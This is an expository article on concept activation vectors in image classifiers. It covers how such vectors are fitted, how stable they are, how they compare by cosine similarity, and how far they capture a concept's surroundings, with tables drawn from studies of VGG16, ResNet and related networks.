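- **Hand X-rays.** They increased the brightness of 20% of the images in one of five age groups.
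- **Synthetic birds.** They generated ten classes of birds, each defined by a single part such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and randomised all other parts.

For each test image, they subtracted the activations without the concept from the activations with it, which gives the direction in which the concept moved that image's activations. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the fitted vector, and averaged it over the images. They also measured how well each vector separated images with and without the concept, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

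The pattern vector was significantly closer to the measured direction than a linear SVM's vector in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating the images, as in the two-unit example. Pahde and colleagues report the same trends for two newer networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and for other linear classifiers.

They also looked at the units with the largest weights in the timestamp vectors. The pattern vector's top units mainly responded to the timestamp, while the classifiers' top units included some that responded to unrelated features. Rescaling the activations before training, which they say researchers often skip, brought the classifiers closer to the measured direction but did not make them match it.

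The benchmark favours the pattern vector, because the average of the differences between paired images is a difference of two means, which is what the pattern vector estimates. The experiment is still informative because it tests whether this estimate works in a real network with thousands of inputs. It shows that the pattern vector best matches how activations change when the concept appears, but it does not show that this is the correct direction in every sense.

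The added concepts are also unusually independent of the rest of the image, because a program can put a timestamp on any photograph. Natural concepts often appear together, as cars do with roads, so the difference of means for cars would also include roads. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

They recommend the pattern vector for describing or altering how a network represents a concept, but think a separating vector may be better for deciding whether an image contains the concept. Their example of the second use is a concept bottleneck model, which converts activations into concept scores and makes its predictions from those. Net2Vec's vectors are separating vectors, so their success at segmentation and classification does not justify reading their weights as a description of the concept.

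### How much the random negatives matter

A CAV also depends on which random images serve as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau measure this by fitting many vectors with the same concept images and different random ones. They compute the variance of each weight across the vectors and add these variances.

For a difference of means, the mean of the concept images stays fixed and only the mean of the N random images changes. The vector's total variance should therefore be $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the units' variances over all the images in the pool. Doubling the number of random images should halve this variance.

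Wenkmann and Garreau prove that penalized logistic regression has the same 1/N rate as N grows and the number of concept images stays fixed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random images surround the average concept image in every direction and that the fitted vector converges.

They then tested these predictions on networks for images, text, tables and combinations of images and text. The main image experiment used ResNet-50 with the Broden concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For each N from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 vectors, each with different negatives from a pool of 1,000 images, and repeated this ten times. They summarised the results for each method with a curve of the form a/N + b. The table gives the values of these curves for one middle layer.

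| Method | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

If variability followed a pure 1/N curve, it would fall 30-fold. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the hinge-loss classifier barely improves, even though Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as approximately 1/N for all methods. The constant b, which does not shrink as N grows, accounts for nearly all of the hinge-loss variability at N = 300. One possible cause is randomness in the training algorithm. If so, more negatives would not make these vectors much more stable.

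To get a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using a difference of means with as many random images as computing time allows. This method had the lowest variability for a given amount of computing time, and they cite an earlier estimate that it is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. For TCAV scores, they recommend averaging several runs with fewer random images each, because the scores can remain variable even when the vector is stable.

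Adding more negatives does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the concept images. Sampling n concept images adds their total variance divided by n to the variance of the difference of means. With 50 concept images and 5,000 random negatives, and equal variance in both sets, the concept images would account for 99% of the variance of that difference.

A stable vector can still be wrong, because the direction it converges to depends on the pool of negatives. A "striped" vector fitted against photographs of animals may differ from one fitted against photographs of buildings, however many images each uses. Wenkmann and Garreau explicitly limit their conclusions to stability and do not rank the methods by performance in applications.

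### Replacing hand annotation

All of these methods require someone to collect or annotate images for each concept. Recent work automates this step in several ways.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of text descriptions for each class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, marks the image regions that match each description. *ConEx* then keeps the concepts that appear in enough of the class's images and together cover enough of the object. For each concept, the positive examples are its own marked regions and the negatives are those of other concepts.

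For convolutional networks, Elisha and colleagues pass each region's mask through the layers along with the image and keep only activations that come from the region. Painting the background black instead would create artificial edges that the network might respond to. They average the difference between the two means over positions to get one weight per unit. The weighted sum of activation maps then shows where the concept appears, as in Net2Vec.

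Using regions instead of whole photographs should keep much of the background out of the vector. But the labels depend on the segmentation model's accuracy. If it often marks the whole head when prompted for a beak, the vector will represent heads. The text descriptions also reflect the features people would use to recognise a class, and the network may use different ones.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) needs no concept labels for training. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the words "a photo of a dog". A small extra network takes the image classifier's averaged activations from all layers and learns to reproduce CLIP's vector for the same image. The score S for any concept is the dot product between the network's output and CLIP's vector for the concept's name.

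To draw a map, *CE-FAM* weights each unit by the average gradient of S with respect to that unit's activation map. This gradient measures how much S would rise if the unit's activations increased slightly. Because the extra network is nonlinear, the weights can change from one image to the next. If it were linear, they would be the same for every image and would form an ordinary concept vector.

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared their maps with those of single units chosen by CLIP-Dissect and by WWW, another method that uses CLIP to label units. The table gives one of their measures for ResNet-50 on Broden, the share of a map's total value that falls inside the annotated region.

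| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CE-FAM* | 0.233 | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.147 | 0.154 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.197 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.170 | 0.146 |
| WWW | 0.179 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.124 | 0.117 |

The combination is clearly better than CLIP-Dissect's single units for objects but worse for materials, and its average advantage is small. The gap was wider in ResNet18, at 0.152 against 0.114. A uniform map would score the share of the image that the concept covers, so parts score low partly because they are small. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of combining units, because *CE-FAM* chooses its weights separately for each image.

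Doumanoglou and colleagues use neither labels nor text. They observe that a position in an image usually shows only one of several mutually exclusive concepts, such as car, plane or sky, so only a few detectors in a good set should respond positively at any one position. They search for directions at right angles to one another, each with a threshold, that come as close to this as possible.

This amounts to choosing a rotation of the activation space. Bau and colleagues had found that random rotations made a layer's units match fewer concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that their rotation made the layers more interpretable than the original units, by measures adapted from earlier work including Network Dissection. Units can therefore be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions available. The fitted directions have no names, so someone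 must still inspect the image patches with the highest scores or compare them with an annotated dataset. The directions are also all at right angles to each other, so the method cannot represent two concepts whose directions overlap.

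## What distances and arithmetic between concept vectors show

Separately fitted concept vectors can point in similar directions, and Fong and Vedaldi use this similarity to study how concepts relate inside a network. The idea comes from word embeddings, vectors learned from text so that words with related meanings tend to lie close together. Net2Vec's vectors can be used the same way and have one dimension for each unit in the layer.

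Fong and Vedaldi first divide each vector by its length, which leaves only its direction. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Why the two tasks give different neighbours

The table lists the nearest neighbours of four concepts in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, with their cosines. The bedroom concept has no segmentation vector because it is a scene, and scenes have no masks.

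| Concept | Nearest in segmentation | Nearest in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | Muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
| House | Building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | Path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| Wheel | Bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | Headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |
| Bedroom | None | Headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84 |

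Fong and Vedaldi suggest that segmentation groups similar kinds of objects, while classification groups objects with their parts. The division is not strict, since "ear" and "tail" are also among the five nearest neighbours of "dog" in segmentation, both at 0.72.

Training explains much of the difference between segmentation and classification vectors. A dog vector trained for segmentation is rarely penalised for marking cats, because few of its training images show both animals. The same applies to a sheep vector that marks horses. In classification, photographs of cats are among the negative examples for "dog". Muzzles and paws, however, appear in many of the same photographs as dogs, so their classification vectors share many positive examples with the dog vector. A concept's neighbour in classification may therefore be something that often appears near it, as a path does near a house.

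Fong and Vedaldi also grouped the vectors with K-means, using 50 clusters for segmentation and 75 for classification. One segmentation cluster contains dogs, cats, horses, sheep, cows and elephants, along with ears, muzzles, tails and fur. Another contains white, blue, sky and cloud, but also candelabrum and ice rink. In their two-dimensional plot of the PASCAL classes, the classification vectors also separated animals by setting, with sheep, cows and horses in one group and cats and dogs in another.

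### How large a cosine chance can produce

Random vectors in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.06. If one compares a random vector with 682 others, the nearest typically has a cosine of about 0.2. The cosine of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" is 13 standard deviations above zero, so it is clearly not due to chance.

Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat because fitted vectors are not spread evenly over all directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues used Interpretable Basis Decomposition to fit 660 vectors for objects and parts in layers of 512 units, then measured the angles between the vectors.

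| | Mean angle | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.7° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.2° | 57.7° | 100° |
| Random vectors (calculated) | 90° | About 78° | About 102° |

The average similarity between concept vectors, which has been cited as support for the idea that interpretable directions should be at right angles, is weak support because random vectors would be even closer to right angles on average. The extremes are more informative, since some pairs are far more similar than chance would produce, while none is unusually opposed.

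*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) finds a similar unevenness in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, rather than annotated concepts, to find the directions. Compared with random vectors, more pairs of directions were strongly aligned, and the directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions.

Such crowding raises the cosines expected by chance. If Net2Vec's vectors effectively filled only 50 of the 256 dimensions, the nearest of 682 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.4. The 0.81 for "cat" would be far above this, but the classification cosine of 0.44 between "dog" and "torso" would be close to it.

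### Adding and subtracting concepts

In word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried similar arithmetic with their segmentation vectors.

| Sum | Nearest concepts |
|---|---|
| Grass + blue − green | Sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10, purple 0.09, water 0.09 |
| Grass − green | Earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18, sand 0.16, patio 0.15 |
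| Tree − wood | Plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29, bush 0.28, green 0.25 |
| Person − torso | Foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09, mountain pass 0.09, backpack 0.09 |

The vector for "sky" has a cosine of only 0.17 with the result of the first sum, an angle of 80 degrees, although "sky" is an appealing answer. About nine times out of ten, a random vector would be closer than this to at least one of the remaining 679 concepts. The table also seems to exclude the concepts in the sum from the possible answers, as is usual with word embeddings. If the vectors for "grass", "blue" and "green" were at right angles to each other, the result would have a cosine of 0.58 with both "grass" and "blue", far above its cosine with "sky".

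Still, "sky" stands out on the list. Only two other concepts reach 0.10, whereas about 37 random vectors would. Subtracting "green" from "grass" removes much of what they share, and the remainder may point in a direction that few concept vectors have in common. The random baseline is therefore a poor comparison for this sum, and the gap between the first and second concepts is better evidence than the 0.17.

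But first place does not establish an analogy either. If s, g, b and n are the unit vectors for sky, grass, blue and green, the cosine is

$$\frac{s \cdot g + s \cdot b - s \cdot n}{\lVert g + b - n \rVert}.$$

"Sky" could rank high for "grass" + "blue" − "green" simply because it is close to "blue", and one of the K-means clusters contains both. Listing the nearest neighbours of "blue" alone would check this. If "sky" already came first, "grass" and "green" would have contributed little. Fong and Vedaldi chose the four sums they report and give no success rate over a larger set, so the arithmetic is more of an illustration than a test.

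*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) is more systematic. It compares 36 vectors for combinations of a colour and a shape in models that process both images and text. In one of these, Google's Gemma, objects with the same colour or the same shape had more similar vectors than objects with neither in common, and it mattered little which colour or shape they shared. This is what one would expect if each vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, in which case

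$$v_{\text{red square}} - v_{\text{red circle}} = v_{\text{blue square}} - v_{\text{blue circle}},$$

and arithmetic would work. The cosines fit this equation but do not prove it. Red squares and red circles also look alike to begin with, so some of the pattern could come from the images alone.

### Comparing networks with each other and with words

Vectors from two networks cannot be compared directly, because their units have no natural correspondence and their layers may differ in size. Fong and Vedaldi instead compare the cosines within each network. They put the unit vectors for C concepts into the rows of a matrix W, so that $WW^T$ contains the cosine of every pair. The distance between networks i and j is then

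$$D_{ij} = \left\lVert W_i W_i^T - W_j W_j^T \right\rVert^2,$$

which adds up the squared differences between matching cosines. Using only the row for one concept shows how differently the two networks place that concept.

They compared 24 sets of vectors for 501 concepts. Of the sets, 22 came from eleven networks and two tasks, and the other two came from language.

- **WordNet** is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Each concept's vector has a 1 for every node on its path through the hierarchy and a 0 elsewhere.
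- **Word2Vec** learns vectors from the contexts in which words appear. Fong and Vedaldi trained it on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

Classification vectors were closer to both than segmentation vectors were. The classification vectors of two self-supervised networks, one trained on sound and one on tracking objects in video, differed considerably from the others.

This measure depends on the overall size of the cosines as well as their pattern. Suppose a language model gives "dog" a cosine of 0.2 with "cat" and 0 with "car". One image network gives 0.8 and 0.4, which is the same order, and another gives 0 and 0.1, which is the reverse. The squared differences sum to 0.52 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the network with the wrong order looks about ten times closer to the language model. The cosines do seem to differ in overall size between Net2Vec's two tasks, since the fifth-nearest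 neighbour of "dog" has a cosine of 0.72 in segmentation and 0.44 in classification. Correlating the cosines, or their ranks, would better test whether classification really matches language more closely than segmentation does.

### How the images change the cosines

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether concepts that occur together get similar vectors. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network on each of three versions. In the first version, every combination was equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the cosine between the two CAVs was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and the cosine was almost as high as between two separately fitted vectors for the same concept.

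We may learn little about the network from the third result. If the probe images followed the same rule, "red" and "triangle" had exactly the same positive images, so almost any network would give them the same vector. The same applies to a test by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. They used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour, and found that every digit's CAV was nearest to its colour's CAV.

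CAVs did much worse in Raman and colleagues' test on photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour. The nearest neighbours varied considerably between training runs. They also used neighbours to fill in missing attributes when an expert had supplied some of the correct ones. Neighbours from CAVs and from another type of learned concept vector reduced the accuracy of species predictions by up to 10%, while neighbours based on how often the labels occurred together improved it.

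Concept vectors built from natural images can also have misleading neighbours. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that "field" was closest to "grass" and "earth", but "hedge" was among the nearest neighbours of "sidewalk". Many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road.

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) reports sensible neighbours for body parts, with "hand" close to "arm" and "foot" close to "leg". Here too the annotations may contribute, because a dot at the wrist marked the hand and a line between joints marked the arm, so the two masks probably overlapped. The same experiments give an idea of how much the vector for a single concept can vary. In the best layers, vectors fitted to people of one apparent size had cosines above 0.7 with vectors fitted to all sizes. This suggests that the network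 represents different sizes similarly, but 0.7 is also roughly the cosine between "dog" and "horse" in Net2Vec.

The cosine between two concept vectors depends on more than how often the concepts occur together. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found that in DINOv2, co-activation explained only 8% of the variation in similarity between directions. Some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. A list of one direction's nearest neighbours would rank the other near the bottom, although both concern the same property.

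Nicolson and colleagues likewise found negative cosines between the vectors for colours that could not occur together, but these were weaker with six colours than with three, as geometry requires. If each pair of k unit vectors has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is k + k(k − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six.

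### How the fitting method changes the cosines

Two CAVs can be similar just because they were fitted with the same negative images. Suppose each vector is the difference between the mean of n positive images and the mean of the same N negatives. If both positive sets are random images with no concept in common, the vectors still share the sampling error from the negatives, and their cosine will be about n/(n + N), which is 0.5 when the sets are equally large. Nicolson and colleagues avoid this by comparing only vectors fitted with different random negatives.

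The choice between pattern and separating vectors can matter even more. Suppose the earlier example with two units and a distractor also had a second concept, which adds 1 to unit 2. The pattern vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would be at right angles. If the images for each concept never contained the other, the separating vectors that cancel the distractor would be (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are exactly opposite.

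The cosine between two concept vectors can also change while the network's function stays the same. In a layer followed by a ReLU, one can divide a unit's activations by 3 and multiply the next layer's weights on that unit by 3 without changing any output. A concept classifier trained without a weight penalty will then have three times the weight on that unit. Rescaling the first unit this way turns the classification vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Multiplying the unit's activations by 3 instead would lower the cosine to −0.8.

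Rescaling a unit's activations does not change Net2Vec's segmentation vectors, because the unit's threshold scales with its activations and its binary maps stay the same. The cosine of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" in segmentation would therefore stay the same, but the cosine of 0.73 between "dog" and "muzzle" in classification might change.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) also questions whether the ordinary dot product is the best measure of similarity. In a vision transformer, concept vectors picked out relevant features found by a sparse autoencoder, but their cosines with those features were small. When vectors are fitted to raw activations, their cosines depend on the units' scales. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before fitting would at least remove this dependence.

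## Whether the vector captures the concept or what usually accompanies it

A horse vector can be accurate even if it detects pasture instead of horses, because most photographs of horses show pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much vectors depend on what usually appears with an object, using ResNet-50 and 148 objects from Broden. Each object appears in at least 150 images and covers at least 1% of the image area. They fitted most vectors to 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested them on 100 of each, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

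### Training a probe on another probe's mistakes

Their main experiment has four steps, shown here for "horse".

1. Train a linear probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 mistakes as the positive examples. The negatives are the same 50 photographs as before.
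4. Test both probes on new photographs, half of which show horses.

The second probe is trained without any photographs labelled "horse". Averaged over the 148 objects, it still reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The mean cosine between the two vectors was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine was 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, and 0.54 between those for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair of different objects.

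An accuracy of 74% therefore cannot show that a vector was fitted to its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that much of the first probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations with features that predict the concept but are not necessary to it. The two numbers do not establish this, because a probe that captured its concept perfectly could produce a similar result.

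Suppose one unit responds to dogs and no other unit in the layer matters. Its activation is about 4 with a dog present and between 0 and 3 without one. A probe with its threshold at 2.5 will accept a few photographs without dogs, all with activations near 3. A second probe trained to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives will use the same unit, because the false positives were selected by its activation. The second probe will therefore detect dogs very well, even though the first probe didn't use the background.

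Another problem with the cosine is that both probes use the same negatives, which alone could give two differences of means a cosine of about 0.5. Classifier vectors may not behave exactly the same way, but 0.62 is less impressive compared with 0.5 than with 0.44. A useful control would repeat the experiment with a concept that has no usual background, such as a timestamp pasted onto random photographs. If the second probe recovered most of the accuracy there too, the 74% would be weak evidence about backgrounds.

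The misclassified photographs are better evidence than the numbers. Many of those for "building" show sky, and those for "car" show roads and buildings, which often appear alongside the concept. Those for "dog" mostly show other animals, which is a different kind of error. A cat shares fur, legs and ears with a dog, so a vector that accepts cats may have captured part of what a dog looks like, and the dog vectors do raise the network's scores for dog breeds.

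The cosines between the vectors for different objects also suggest that context matters. The "toilet" vector is close to "countertop" and "towel" (0.50) and has a cosine of −0.37 with "sky", as one would expect if it partly detects bathrooms.

### Three measures that look past ordinary accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other ways to test a vector. The simplest, which they call hard accuracy, measures the vector's accuracy after a background swap. They keep the object in each test image and replace everything around it with a random image that does not contain the concept. A horse vector that relies on pasture should then fail to detect the horse.

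Their segmentation score measures how much of a vector's positive response comes from the object. For an image x, they divide the classifier's bias b equally among the H × W positions and add it to the weighted activations:

$$\phi_{ij}(x) = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_k w_{ijk} A_{ijk}(x).$$

The values of φ add up to the classifier's total score for the image. With negative values set to zero, the measure is the share of the remaining total that lies inside the object's mask, averaged over the test images.

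Multiplying the weights and the bias by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, but changing only the bias can change it. In the toy layer from the start, the weighted map was 10 and 4 at the two concept positions and −1 at the other two. The bias is split equally among the four positions, so a bias of −8 subtracts 2 from each. Only the concept positions stay positive, and the score is 1. A bias of 8 adds 2 to each position and lowers the score to 18/20, or 0.9, although the vector is the same.

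Augmentation robustness tests whether a change that leaves the concept in place moves the activations along the vector. The changes are a horizontal flip, added noise, conversion to greyscale, and a swapped background. If Δa is the resulting change in activations and w has length 1, then

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|w \cdot \Delta a|}{\lVert \Delta a \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the absolute cosine between the vector and the change, so R is 1 when the two are always at right angles.

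Robustness scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. With 100,352 weights, a random vector would score about 0.997 on any of the four changes, higher than every unpooled method that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested. A high score therefore does not show that a vector has captured anything. Robustness is more useful for comparing vectors that also detect the concept.

The table gives the main results. "Mask-fitted" vectors are trained to predict the object's mask at each position, and "pooled" vectors give each unit the same weight at every position. Each averaged vector is halfway between a classifier vector and a mask-fitted one.

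| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Share of positive response in mask | Robustness to swapped background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-fitted | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Averaged | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
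| Mask-fitted, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Averaged, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Swapping the background removes most of the classifier vector's advantage over guessing. Replacing an entire image that lacks the concept gives another image that lacks it, so the vector should still reject about 83% of those. Its overall score of 0.551 then implies that it accepts only about 27% of the objects on new backgrounds, compared with 17% of images without the object.

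Some of this loss may come from the threshold. If the new backgrounds lower every score by a similar amount, a vector could still rank horse images above others, even though most horse images now score below the old threshold. Measuring AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, would distinguish a shift in the scores from a failure to recognise the object.

The segmentation scores also lack a baseline. A uniform map would score the average share of the image that the objects cover, and without that figure, 0.161 could be well above chance or close to it. The scores do show that the mask-fitted vectors place more of their response on the object, as expected, since they were trained to do so.

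### What masks gain and what they cost

Mask-fitted vectors lose much less accuracy when the background changes. Without pooling, their accuracy falls by 4 points, from 0.633 to 0.590, while that of the classifier vectors falls by 28. This is partly because mask-fitted vectors start from a lower accuracy, but they are also more accurate than the classifier vectors after the change.

Synthesised images support the same conclusion. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues started from random images and adjusted them until the network's activations aligned with a vector. Images made for the mask-fitted vectors had less water around boats, less road around cars and less grass or hay around horses.

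Fitting the vector to a mask makes it better at locating the object but much worse at detecting whether the object is present at all, because the score at test time is a sum over the whole image. A small horse occupies only a few of the 49 positions, and slight errors at all the others can outweigh it.

Pooling recovers much of this loss, raising accuracy from 0.633 to 0.728. It also makes the mask-fitted vectors for different objects less alike, lowering their average cosine similarity from 0.336 to 0.055. The resemblance without pooling may arise because photographers tend to put objects near the middle. Vectors with separate weights for each position can then learn "something in the centre" for every object, which helps predict masks but doesn't help distinguish one object from another.

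Training on masks also pushes a vector towards texture. In the visualisations for "car", the classifier vector often responded to wheels and the road beneath them, while the mask-fitted vector responded to shiny metal. A wheel is good evidence of a car, but a mask-fitted vector is trained to respond across the whole car, and paint and metal cover more of it than wheels do. Even if such a vector doesn't respond to the background, it may still respond to other objects with similar surfaces, such as refrigerators.

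Some concepts, such as "greyscale photograph", apply to the whole image and so have no mask to fit. Masks also take a lot of work to draw. Where masks exist, averaging the classifier and mask-fitted vectors is a reasonable compromise. After pooling, the average keeps the classifier's accuracy of 0.848 and raises accuracy on swapped backgrounds from 0.571 to 0.586. Training one vector on both objectives at once worked less well, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found it difficult to optimise reliably.

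### Is a swapped background a fair test?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues treat the altered images as rare but plausible examples, like a horse on a beach. That seems generous, because a random background can put a horse in a kitchen, at the wrong size, lit from the wrong side and with a hard edge around it. ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary photographs and may represent such a horse poorly. The concept vector would then fail because the horse is missing from the activations, even if the vector had never relied on pasture.

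Late in the network, the activation at each position depends on a large part of the image, so changing the background also changes the activations inside the object's mask. A response inside the mask therefore does not prove that the object caused it.

One could check this by pasting each horse into another horse photograph, after removing the original animal and filling the hole. These images would have the same artificial edges but a typical setting. If accuracy fell only on unrelated backgrounds, the cause would probably be the vector's use of context, but if it fell on both kinds of background, the cause would probably be the editing.

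The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because every method is tested on the same edited images. The small drop in the mask-fitted vectors' scores also suggests that the editing leaves some of the object's features detectable. These may be mainly textures, though, which cutting and pasting probably preserves better than an object's fit with its surroundings.

Benchmarks for image classifiers involve the same trade-off between control and realism. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto photographs of scenes, including mismatched pairs such as a water bird on land. It also introduces a set of generated dog images. In the training images, 90% of companion dogs appear on snow and 90% of working dogs appear in jungle, while the test images include every combination. Generating the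 whole picture avoids the visible edges that pasting can leave. A similar set of images could test concept vectors.

### Why pattern vectors win one test and lose another

In tests by Pahde and colleagues, pattern vectors came closest to the measured concept direction, but here they have the lowest accuracy on swapped backgrounds. Much of the difference comes from the concepts tested, since horses have natural surroundings and pasted timestamps do not.

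Suppose a horse adds c to the average activations and grass adds g. Grass appears in a share $q_1$ of the photographs with horses and a share $q_0$ of those without. If the two effects simply add up, the difference of means is

$$h = c + (q_1 - q_0)\, g.$$

As with the distractor in the two-unit example, the vector is exactly c only when grass is equally common in both sets. The proof by Pahde and colleagues that pattern vectors withstand noise also assumes this, since it requires the noise to be independent of the concept label. If 80% of the horse photographs show grass and only 10% of the others do, the vector becomes c + 0.7g. Collecting more photographs with the same proportions of grass only makes the estimate of this mixture more precise.

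A classifier can do better than an average if the data contain exceptions. In an example from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images. The one exception barely changes the average but can shift a classifier's boundary. In their experiments with 10 to 250 positive images, classifier and mask-fitted vectors became more accurate as the training set grew, while pattern vectors were already accurate with few images and did not improve.

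With swapped backgrounds, the pattern vector's accuracy was only slightly lower than the classifier vector's (0.535 against 0.551), and pattern vectors are weaker detectors in general. Robustness supports the explanation more directly because it involves no threshold. The change in activations caused by swapping the background had an average absolute cosine of 0.092 with the pattern vector, 0.062 with the classifier vector and 0.010 with the mask-fitted vector.

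A vector that picks up everything accompanying a concept can be useful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest using pattern vectors to remove biases from a model, where one may want to suppress every feature correlated with the unwanted one. Here the concept is itself the confounder, as it is in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which also describes pattern vectors as the better choice when there is noise.

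### The same concept in another dataset

If a vector also includes a concept's surroundings, fitting it to photographs with different surroundings should change it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared two of the image collections in Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), by using each to explain the same ResNet18 scene classifier.

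For each of 32 concepts that were common enough in both ADE20k and Pascal, one vector was fitted per collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.087. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", while "sofa" had a cosine of −0.009 despite AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91. In this layer of 512 units, the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a typical pair was barely more similar than two random vectors.

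The low cosine between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors does not prove that they detect different things. If two units always have the same activation, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every image the same score, even though they are at right angles. Many units in a real layer vary together, so very different vectors can give images similar scores. Testing each vector on the other dataset's images would show how much the difference matters. Comparing vectors learned from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is sampling error.

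The collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A "bed" vector fitted to Pascal could therefore pick up sleeping cats, and one fitted to ADE20k could pick up lamps and curtains.

Labels for single units also changed between the two collections. Of the 123 units that passed Network Dissection's threshold on both, 60 had very different labels according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' main text, and 69 according to their supplement. Unit 239 was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Its IoU for "horse" was 0.171 on Pascal but 0.011 on ADE20k.

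Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold can produce such changes even if the unit behaves consistently. In a collection with few horses, most of the positions marked for a horse unit must fall on something else.

Some disagreements also come from vocabulary. Broden labels the same vehicle "autobus" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that units with two labels rarely respond to two concepts, because only 7 of the 69 exceed an IoU of 0.04 for both labels in the same collection. But many of the zeros in their table are for names such as "bus" and "tvmonitor", which ADE20k apparently does not use, so the check is weaker than it looks. The split vocabulary could also affect the false-positive experiment, since a photograph labelled "autobus" would count as having no "bus".

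Another of their results helps to explain why probes readily rely on a concept's surroundings. They compared how well linear models could detect Broden's concepts with how well a scene classifier recognised its scenes, using a version of average precision that adjusts for how common each concept or scene is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. If a bathroom is easier to recognise than a bathtub, a probe trained only on image labels can detect many of the images that contain bathtubs by recognising bathrooms.

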